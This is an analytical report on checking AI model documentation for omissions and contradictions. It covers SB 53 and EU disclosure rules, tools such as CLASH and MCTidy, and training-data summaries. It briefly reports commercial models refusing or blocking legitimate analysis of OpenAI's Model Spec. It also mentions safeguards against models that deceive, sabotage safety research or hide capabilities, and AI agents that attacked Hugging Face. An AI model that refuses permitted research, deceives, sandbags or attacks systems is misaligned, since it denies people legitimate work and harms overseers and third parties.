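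### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over such a rule. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them and had therefore broken SB 53.

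According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to redirect suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse the model, so they don't answer the allegation.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. It said the disputed safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that its internal experts had confirmed this.

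The critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

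OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm on its own. But the company interpreted the framework in the system card for the same release the rule applied to. If a developer can do that freely, the framework has little authority over the card. SB 53 allows developers to change a framework, but clarifying it in a system card is not obviously the same as publishing a modified framework with a justification.

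The factual question is also difficult, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It cautiously treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but relied on proxy tests and expert judgement to conclude that the safeguards for autonomy weren't necessary.

Software could have flagged this release, because the card reported the High rating and the Midas Project found no sign of the safeguards. Deciding whether the release violated the framework would still have required a legal reading of the framework and a better test of the model.

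### When there is no card to compare

A framework can also apply to models that the public can't use. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026), and Johnston agreed, that the internal model appeared to have met the framework's criteria for Critical cybersecurity capability, a level that requires safeguards before development can continue.

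Comparing public documents would be of little use here, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the law doesn't require them to publish these summaries.

California sued OpenAI over the attack and related incidents on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about its monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’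 summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.

These are allegations, but they show that general law on business conduct can apply to an AI developer's safety claims much as it does to a false app label. The state's case relies on what the agents did, not on a contradiction between OpenAI's public documents.

### Documents for EU regulators

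Article 53 of the EU AI Act creates separate documents for different readers. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out three:

- The public gets a training-content summary, which has to follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.
- Companies that build the model into their own AI systems, known as downstream providers, get information on its capabilities and limitations.
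- The AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation.

The training-content summary and the technical documentation resemble a label and a policy more closely than most AI documents do. The same provider writes both about the same model. The summary has a fixed template, and the technical documentation has a standard form in the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the form covers eight topics, including the training process, the data, computing resources and energy consumption. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

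However, the schema is less uniform than Google's. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that signatories "may choose" to use the form, so they can also document the same information another way. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation and lets those contents vary with the model's size and risk profile.

The main obstacle is access. The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Model providers must make the items for downstream providers available without being asked, but regulators get theirs only by making a request that states its legal basis and purpose. Regulators could compare this information with the public summary, but they must keep it confidential, so an outside researcher could not make the comparison and might never learn the details of a mismatch.

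Article 53 doesn't specify which document prevails if they conflict. A regulator would probably rely more on the detailed technical documentation, but the provider wrote that too. Some models may have no second document, because providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical and downstream documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. Open-source providers must still publish the training-content summary.

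### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a large developer, 3% of turnover is far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

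Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many developers had published only brief training-content summaries or none, and the Commission contacted those that had not published the form. In those cases, there was no public document to compare.

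A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't respond. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes this request and an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

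Downstream providers may be able to make a more useful comparison than the public can, because they receive documentation that the model's provider need not publish. They can compare it with the system card and with how the model behaves in their own products, and they can report any contradictions through a channel the AI Office has opened for them.

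## Can software find omissions and contradictions in AI documentation?

Software can find many omissions in AI documentation, but people still need to check the results. It uses a checklist instead of the fixed categories on a privacy label. Contradictions are harder to find because AI documents have no such categories, so the software must first identify passages about the same subject and then check whether they conflict. In 2026, researchers used this approach to confirm five contradictions in workplace policies and five in OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Neither study compared a model card with a system card.

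### Checking for omissions with a checklist

A checker can't rely on headings to find information in AI documents. Besides the many names for usage information, Mamirov and colleagues found 52 section names for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence. The team therefore built software that searches by topic. Its checklist has eight sections, with 23 items according to the paper's text and 36 according to the paper's table. Safety evaluation is worth 25 of the 100 points, critical risks such as cyberattacks 20, and training data 15.

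For each item, the software searches the web for the model's cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then each rate the information found as "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority rating determines the points. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

The paper doesn't compare these ratings with human ones, so their accuracy is unknown. A vote among three models can correct one model's misreading, but it can't help if the search misses a document, because all three models read the same search results. A rating of "Absent" may therefore mean that the developer didn't publish the information or that the software didn't find it.

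The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points (74%). They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% for child safety. These figures may overstate the problem because the sample included vision models, for which some of these tests may make little sense.

### How an agent compared with a human team

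*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of accuracy. The index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its model. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team searched the companies' public documents by hand and also gave the same task to an agent, a language model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own.

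On average, the agent missed information that the human team had found on 8 indicators per company, and found information that the team had missed on 13. It did better than the team for five companies and tied with it for Alibaba. The team's search took weeks of work.

The agent was best at finding information scattered over many pages, such as usage policies and procedures for reporting incidents. On these "downstream" topics, it added information for 3 to 14 indicators per company. On "upstream" topics, such as training data and computing power, it added information for at most one indicator and missed up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information requires close reading of a few documents, such as model cards. Comparing two documents also requires close reading, so the result is discouraging for a contradiction check. But the agent ran on Claude 4, and newer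 models may be better at this.

People still reviewed everything the agent found. The team's own mistakes were mainly omissions, but the agent also returned irrelevant information that looked relevant, and telling the difference often took expertise. For example, a statement that a model can generate text doesn't earn the point for capabilities, because that point is for disclosing which abilities the developer specifically trained for.

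The experts didn't always agree either. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 138, or about one in ten. Khatun and Bello's two readers of privacy policies disagreed at a similar rate. The companies then saw their draft scores and clarified or updated their disclosures for about 19 indicators on average, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. Some of that increase may come from new disclosures, but a reviewer should still treat an omission as provisional until the developer has had a chance to respond.

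### A checklist is not a second document

A completeness score compares a document with a checklist, not with another document, so it depends heavily on what the checklist includes. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best developers, with about 80% of the points. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The two studies may have scored different xAI models, but they also weight topics differently. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of Mamirov and colleagues' score. Wan and colleagues give about a third of theirs to upstream topics, on which xAI earned at most 3 of 34 points.

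A completeness score also can't show whether two documents agree. The table shows an invented model with a model card and a technical report:

| Item | Model card | Technical report | Checklist applied to both together | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Present | Match |
| Tests of resistance to misuse | Not stated | Results of three tests | Present | Omission from the model card |
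| Number of parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion | Present | Contradiction |
| Child-safety tests | Not stated | Not stated | Absent | No mismatch |

The checklist finds the missing child-safety tests, which a comparison would overlook, but it misses the other two problems. Mamirov and colleagues' software has this limitation because it pools everything it finds about a model. It can miss an omission from one document if another document includes the information, and it could still give a rating of "Detailed" when two figures are incompatible.

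To find what one document omits, the software would have to complete the checklist separately for each document. MCTidy, a tool described in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), does much of this. It uses a language model to move the contents of an existing card into the template by Mitchell and colleagues, with two added sections, and writes "Not available" where the card has no relevant information. Two cards in the same template are much easier to compare.

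The team tested MCTidy on 48 long, popular model cards from Hugging Face. It misplaced content in only 1.9% of sections. In a typical card, it lost 4.5% of the pieces of information, and a checker could mistake a lost piece for an omission by the developer. Invented content is more worrying because it can hide a real omission. People had to correct invented or misinterpreted content in 10.2% of all sections, and in the ethical considerations section of 15 of the 48 cards. A checker should therefore require a quotation from the original card for every item it marks as present.

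### Finding contradictions without a schema

A label check looks for conflicts within a short list of categories. Without such a list, any sentence might contradict any other, and the number of pairs grows quickly. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 personnel policies from a local government, whose 1,755 clauses form more than 1.5 million pairs.

The team counts two clauses as contradictory if there is a situation where both apply and obeying one means breaking the other. A leave policy for professors doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because the two never apply to the same employee.

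CLASH works in two stages. The retrieval stage finds pairs worth examining:

1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause about what the clause does and whom it covers. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could otherwise concern leave, overtime or purchases.
2. The software converts each expanded clause into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
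3. A language model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one. The software looks for clauses similar to both the real and the imaginary clause, and keeps the 25 best matches for each. This leaves about 31,000 pairs.
4. A small, cheap model discards the pairs that clearly don't conflict, which leaves 490.

In the judging stage, a stronger model examines each of the 490 pairs along with the five clauses before and after each clause in its original document. The surrounding clauses often contain an exception that resolves the conflict.

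To test the method, the team planted 100 contradictions in the policies. The retrieval stage kept 92 of them. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, CLASH confirmed 76 and reported 5 false ones. When the judge was given only the two clauses, without the surrounding text, it confirmed 81 but reported 29 false ones. Giving the judge tools to search for more evidence made the results worse.

The team also tried a simpler method, giving a language model a whole document and asking it to find internal contradictions. The model found over 90% of the planted contradictions but reported seven or eight false ones for each real one.

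These results probably overstate how well CLASH would do on AI documents. Its judges found 82–94% of the planted contradictions within a single local-government policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies, and comparing a model card with a system card also means finding contradictions between two documents. The team also did not count a reported pair as a false alarm if it combined a planted clause with an unrelated real one.

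Contradictions that nobody planted are also much rarer. When the team ran CLASH on 27 volumes of a US Defense Department personnel manual, two of 30 candidate contradictions were real. One volume gave people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses, while another required managers to choose a military spouse who was among the best applicants. The team confirmed three more contradictions in the regulations of the University of South Florida, where two policies named different forms for reporting discrimination. It found none in the local government's original policies.

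Two confirmed contradictions from 30 candidates is still a good result for a 750-page manual, and AI documents can also run to hundreds of pages. The manual had about 3.3 clauses per page. At that rate, the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have about 1,000 clauses and half a million pairs of clauses to compare.

Retrieval may be harder for AI documents than for personnel policies. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well software matches passages from papers and code repositories to the fields of a model card or its equivalent for datasets. The best language model's top match was correct 63.5% of the time, compared with less than 14% for two tools that rank texts by similarity. A contradiction check built on those matches would often compare the wrong passages. The study also provides 2,541 sets for testing, each linking a paper, a code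 repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset.

### Contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The researchers used a language model to divide the document into 405 rules, each with a condition ("if the user asks for a translation") and a required behaviour.

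The 405 rules form over 80,000 pairs, so the team grouped rules on related topics and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts within each group. The Model Spec assigns each section a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones, which settles conflicts between levels. The team therefore grouped only rules from the same level. Few pairs of AI documents have such a ranking, so a checker comparing them would have more conflicts to report.

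The model could report a conflict only if it described a specific situation, explained why no response could satisfy both rules, and showed that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the problem. Two people then independently reviewed each report. The table compares this method with some simpler ones:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
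| Whole document given to an agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Rules grouped by section, with the three-part argument | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Rules grouped by topic, without the argument | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Rules grouped by topic, with the argument | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Each part of the method helped. Grouping by topic brought together rules from distant sections, and requiring an argument cut the number of reports from 221 to 13. The reviewers rejected all 16 reports from the cheapest method.

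In one confirmed case, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes that the user didn't request, while another requires the code to run. In another case, a developer's software requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model must either add a comment that the software can't handle or leave a false statement uncorrected.

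Another of the five is less convincing, because it probably isn't a contradiction by the study's own definition. A parent describes putting their child at risk and asks the model to tell them they aren't a bad parent. One rule says the model "may" follow norms of politeness, and another tells it not to flatter users. A model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first permits politeness but doesn't require it.

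OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. Nobody knows how many contradictions the Model Spec contains, so the study can't show how many the software missed.

The method should suit the conditional rules in safety frameworks better than the facts and results in system cards. Refusals are another practical obstacle. Commercial models often refused to analyse the Model Spec in depth until the team replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones. Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most requests because of restrictions related to cybersecurity. System cards discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, so checking them might trigger more refusals.

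### Why the checker needs a separate question

Language models can overlook a contradiction while doing another task. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with short tax cases that contained 108 planted contradictions. In one case, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in the same year. Six models had to calculate the tax due, or give no answer if the facts didn't determine one.

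The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer only 0–15% of the contradictory ones. In 63–76% of the contradictory cases, they gave the same answer as if the contradiction weren't there. But when asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models detected 75–83% of the contradictions. All six models falsely reported a contradiction in only 0–5.5% of ordinary cases.

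If a system card gives two dates for the same event and a prompt asks a language model for the date, the model may well return only one. Software that fills in a schema for each document and then compares the entries would then miss the conflict. It should therefore prompt the model in a separate step to check whether any statements in the document contradict each other.

The models were much worse at judging whether something was missing. They reported missing facts in 80% of the ordinary cases, although these cases had known answers. Such reports could be reasonable, since a strict tax adviser might also ask for a taxpayer's age or other deductions. But without a checklist, a model that checks system cards for gaps would probably report some in almost every card.

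The study covers only one area of law, and its models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are weaker than Claude Opus 5, which Xie and colleagues used. The gap between solving and checking may be smaller for newer models. A separate question is still worth asking because it takes only one extra request.

### When two figures only seem to conflict

The many numbers in model documentation can be harder to compare than they look, and a second tool from Toma and colleagues shows why. MCGenie writes new model cards from the files in a model's repository, such as its research paper and configuration files, and cites its sources. The team generated cards for the same 48 models. Two language models then compared each section with the files it cited, and a third settled their disagreements.

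This jury found no errors in 26 of the cards. The other 22 averaged 1.4 incorrect sections out of 34. About 60% of the errors misstated the cited source, for example by giving the wrong dataset size. About 23% were claims the sources didn't support, and the remaining 17% involved citations the jury couldn't verify. These percentages come from only about two dozen errors, and the team didn't confirm by hand that each one was real. At least two probably weren't real errors, because the team had removed or shortened files before giving them to the jury.

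In a few cases, the generated card was wrong, or seemed to be, because the developer's own documents gave different figures. For BLOOM, an open multilingual language model from 2022, MCGenie gave a vocabulary size (the number of words and word pieces the model can process) of 250,880 and cited both the configuration file and the paper. The configuration file gives that number, but the paper gives 250,680. Toma and colleagues treat this as a conflict between the sources.

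The two figures probably count different things. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a vocabulary of 250,680 items "with 200 tokens reserved" for possible future uses, and adding those 200 gives 250,880. It also says the vocabulary size had to be divisible by 128 to run efficiently on the hardware, and only the larger figure is.

BLOOM's model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, supports this explanation. The card lists 3,596,615,680 embedding parameters, the numbers that represent the model's vocabulary, with 14,336 for each vocabulary item. Dividing the total by 14,336 gives 250,880 items. The paper's wording is still ambiguous, since a reader could take the 200 reserved tokens to be part of the 250,680.

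The jury found a similar conflict for Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The generated card stated, citing the research paper, that the model divides sound into 80 frequency bands, but the configuration file gives 128. The model card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, explains that this version uses 128 bands instead of the 80 in earlier large models. The paper is correct about the earlier models, but MCGenie applied its figure to the wrong version.

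Software that compared only the numbers would report a contradiction in both cases. Reading the surrounding text, as CLASH does, might be enough for BLOOM, because the paper mentions the reserved tokens in the same sentence as the vocabulary size. It would be less likely to help with Whisper, because the explanation is in a third document. A checker therefore needs to record which model version each figure refers to and what was counted. It also needs to look for an explanation in the developer's other documents before it reports a contradiction.

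## Can statements about training data be cross-checked?

Software can compare a developer's statements about training data with each other, but outsiders can rarely check whether they are true. The comparison has become easier since mid-2026, because most major developers now answer the same questions in the EU's training-content summary. But many of their answers are too vague to contradict other statements, and few developers of open models name their training data at all.

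### Does a chat app's developer train on users' chats?

An AI chat app is the closest match to the apps in the label studies. It has a privacy label and a privacy policy, and its developer also publishes documents about the model behind it. Many users will want to know whether the company trains its models on their conversations.

Privacy labels are little help in checking statements about training data. Developers must give a purpose for the data they collect, but neither Apple's nor Google's list of purposes included training AI models when the stores introduced their labels. The nearest entries were "analytics", "app functionality" and Apple's catch-all "other purposes". A company that trains on chats could therefore fill in the same label as one that only stores them, and comparing each label with the company's policy would find nothing wrong with either.

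Privacy policies disclose more about training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed the policies of six US developers with a coding scheme based mainly on California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. But the policies often lacked essential information, so a checker would have to mark many items "not stated".

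Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers people who use Claude for themselves, but not data the company processes for business customers. The rules on a user's chats can therefore depend on the account, but the Claude app's store page has one label for all users.

In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic lists chats that users submit as feedback, chats flagged for violating its usage policy, and chats from users who have opted in. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which EU law requires, includes feedback and chats that users allow the company to use, but doesn't mention flagged chats.

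A checker should report this omission, but it may not be an error, because the notice covers Anthropic's models in general and the summary covers only one of them. Flagged chats may have been used to train other models, such as ones that detect misuse.

The phrase "opted in" also seems to conflict with Anthropic being one of the six developers that appeared to train on chats by default. Both descriptions could fit a consent screen with the permission already switched on. Anthropic's terms may also have changed between the documents.

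### What providers must disclose in the EU summary

The template for the summary comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which aims for a "common minimal baseline". In its guidance for providers, the European Commission describes three parts:

- **General information** identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of training content and their approximate size.
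- **Data sources** covers public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data (data that AI models generated).
- **Data processing** covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so the amount of detail required depends on the source of the data. Providers must disclose the most about scraped data, including the names of their crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

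Providers have to disclose much less about licensed data. They must state whether they have commercial agreements with rightsholders and what types of content these cover, but not who the rightsholders are. They have to name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known. For user data, they must state whether they trained on interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products.

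Providers report the size of their training data in broad ranges. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a provider would tick the same box for 11 trillion tokens as for 100 trillion. A checker could find a contradiction with a technical report only if the report's figure fell in a different range.

### Which providers have published a summary?

The EU obligation to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025 for new models, but hardly any summaries existed five months later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI in January 2026. It found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. Microsoft had a similarly structured file for its Phi-4 model but had not presented it as the EU summary.

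Providers are supposed to publish a summary of a model's training content no later than its EU release. Most of the large developers published theirs as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began and more than three months after the model's EU release.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, runs a website called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which listed 80 summaries by early December. All six large developers had at least one. The group also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That number is provisional, partly because models can share a summary if its contents would be identical.

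The group grades summaries for transparency and usefulness using the method Blankvoort and colleagues developed. An evaluator gives no, half or full marks on each of up to 242 small questions, and more important questions count for more. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. The best grades went mainly to small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

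A good grade doesn't show that a summary is true, because the evaluators usually can't see the training data. A developer can also get a good grade because it used licensed data, about which the template requires little information. Bria reported training only on licensed data, and Blankvoort and colleagues gave its summary 87% for transparency.

### Comparing a summary with other documents

A model's card is the obvious document to compare with its summary, but cards often contain little about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the information in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as very brief and far below the template's level of detail. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only refers readers to another card. Comparing a summary with cards like these would reveal many omissions and few contradictions.

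Anthropic's training notice is a better match for the Claude Opus 5 summary because it covers several of the same items:

| Item | Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's training notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected pages | The crawler respects password protection | The crawler does not access them | Match |
| Robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid | The crawler respects it "where appropriate" | The crawler respects it | Weaker promise in the summary |
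| Data from other companies | Licensed and other private datasets | Datasets bought or obtained through agreements | Match |
| Physical texts | Listed under "other sources" | Listed under third-party datasets | Match under different headings |
| Chats submitted as feedback | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Chats used with the user's permission | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Chats flagged for policy violations | Not stated | Yes | Omission from the summary |

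Yes-or-no entries would not show the difference on robots.txt, as with OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3-Codex, but a website owner would want to know what the exceptions are.

Summaries from different companies are harder to compare than their shared template suggests. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "No" to training on user interactions with the model and "Yes" to training on interactions with other products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both.

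The two companies may be doing much the same thing. The public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI may have read the first question as covering only that model and the second as including chats with older models. Software that checked only the first answer would wrongly report that OpenAI doesn't train on chats.

The companies may also count audio differently. OpenAI reports more than a million hours of it, "represented in part through transcripts". Anthropic marks audio as "Not applicable" but reports synthetic data from speech-to-text models. A transcript might count as audio in OpenAI's summary and as text in Anthropic's.

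Some answers don't fit the form. Asked about licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" and explained that its partnerships can include both access to content and the right to display it. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft, asked in its file for Phi-4 whether it had used public data, answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Maynard, who compared several summaries on a personal blog, found that Google had left three of the six questions about sources blank, which means "not stated" rather than "no".

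The answers about websites are the most disappointing, because a list of domains would be easy to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave categories, such as patent repositories and maths sites. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but hadn't said which version. Each version contains different pages, so readers can't look up what the provider used.

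Comparing two summaries from the same company can still expose a doubtful answer. In the section on web crawling, OpenAI says data collection began in about 2018 for GPT-5.5 but in about March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra, before the company was founded in December 2015. OpenAI may have included pages that somebody else had collected, but the question was about crawlers that it used or that others ran on its behalf.

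### How many open models name their training data?

On Hugging Face, developers can list training datasets in a model's metadata, which software can read directly. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected metadata for 1,922,385 models in August 2025, and only 7.1% had a training dataset listed.

This figure includes a huge number of models that hardly anyone uses. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that 39% named a dataset. Models that people are likely to use therefore name a dataset more often, though most still do not.

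A dataset name may also be uninformative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most common dataset entry among 1.86 million models was "imagefolder", a generic name that doesn't identify which images the developer used.

### Tracing a licence from dataset to application

When developers do name their datasets, software can follow a licence through several stages of reuse. Jewitt and colleagues did this as follows:

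1. They took models with at least one "like" on Hugging Face and used the metadata to find the older models these came from.
2. They linked each model to the datasets in its metadata or in the metadata of those older models.
3. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that mentioned a model, and checked that the code actually loaded it.
4. They kept complete chains from dataset to model to application, leaving out applications that no GitHub user had starred.

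This gave 124,278 chains. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, model and application all had one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-Clause. These licences allow almost any reuse, but people who pass the work on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. The team used ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence texts, to look for both:

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
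|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Much of the gap probably exists because GitHub users usually add a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users tend to enter the licence's name in the model card.

Copyright notices also get lost as datasets are used in models and models are used in applications. Of 58 links between a model and a properly documented dataset, only 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links between an application and a properly documented model, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. The first result comes from a small sample, and both results depend on matching the notice's exact wording, so a credit worded differently would count as lost.

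Jewitt and colleagues call the practice "permissive washing" and warn that people who rely on these labels may be reusing work in ways its licence doesn't allow. Missing licence text is probably the smaller problem, since anyone can look up Apache 2.0. A missing copyright notice is harder to replace because users may not know whom to credit. For example, one widely used version of Google's BERT language model includes the licence text but names no copyright holder.

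These results are partly encouraging for a document checker, because comparing a licence label with the files beside it requires no language model and both come from the same developer. But the method can't be applied to most models, because a chain can start only from a dataset that somebody has named.

### What changes in a fine-tuned model?

Many open models are fine-tuned, which means that somebody trained an existing model further for a new purpose. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. The licences differed in 15% of the pairs, and the derived model's licence tended to be more permissive. Derived models that replaced Google's Gemma licence, which forbids some uses, most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such restrictions.

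Unlike most pairs of AI documents, the licences of a parent model and a model derived from it have a clear order of authority. Somebody who fine-tunes a model generally can't cancel the conditions of the original licence. A checker could therefore flag a derived model whose licence is looser than its parent's, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether the parent's licence allowed the change.

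The card of a derived model was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Much of the missing information may be in the parent's card, so a checker should look there before it reports an omission. With EU summaries, it would likewise have to read the original model's summary, because a company that modifies somebody else's model needs to describe only the data it added.

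### Evidence from outside the documents

A tester can record an app's traffic while it sends data. Training an AI model, by contrast, takes place on the developer's own computers, usually before the public can use the model, so outsiders have to work out afterwards what data went into it. They can sometimes show that a developer used a source it didn't disclose, but they can almost never rule out undisclosed sources.

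Released datasets are the most direct evidence, because anyone can search them for a particular website or book. But a release shows only what the developer chose to publish, so it can't rule out that the developer also trained on other data.

A website's server logs are the nearest equivalent to a traffic recording. They show which pages a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched, so the site's owner can test a company's promise to respect robots.txt. But the owner needs to know the crawler's name, and the AI Accountability Lab found that some companies, such as Mistral, had not disclosed theirs. The logs also can't show whether the developer trained on the pages it fetched.

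Lawsuits can make internal records public, but they are slow and cover only what the parties dispute. In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. The AI Accountability Lab looked for the scraped domains in Anthropic's summary and found none, so the summary can't be used to confirm or refute the allegation. Courts may decide a case without establishing everything a model trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example, the court ruled partly in Meta's favour because it considered the use of copyrighted material fair.

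Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised a text by giving it the opening and checking whether it continues word for word. A long exact match is good evidence that the model trained on the text, but it doesn't show where the developer got it. A Reddit comment might have come from Reddit, from Common Crawl or from a news article that quoted it. If the model fails to continue the text, that is only weak evidence that it didn't train on it, because models can't reproduce most of what they train on.

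Koch and colleagues planted honey-data on phones, and a user could try something similar with a chat app by typing in an invented phrase and looking for it in later models' answers. Its absence would not show that the company had left the chat out of training, because the phrase would be a few words among trillions and developers filter personal information out of chats before training.

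## Can reported evaluation results be cross-checked?

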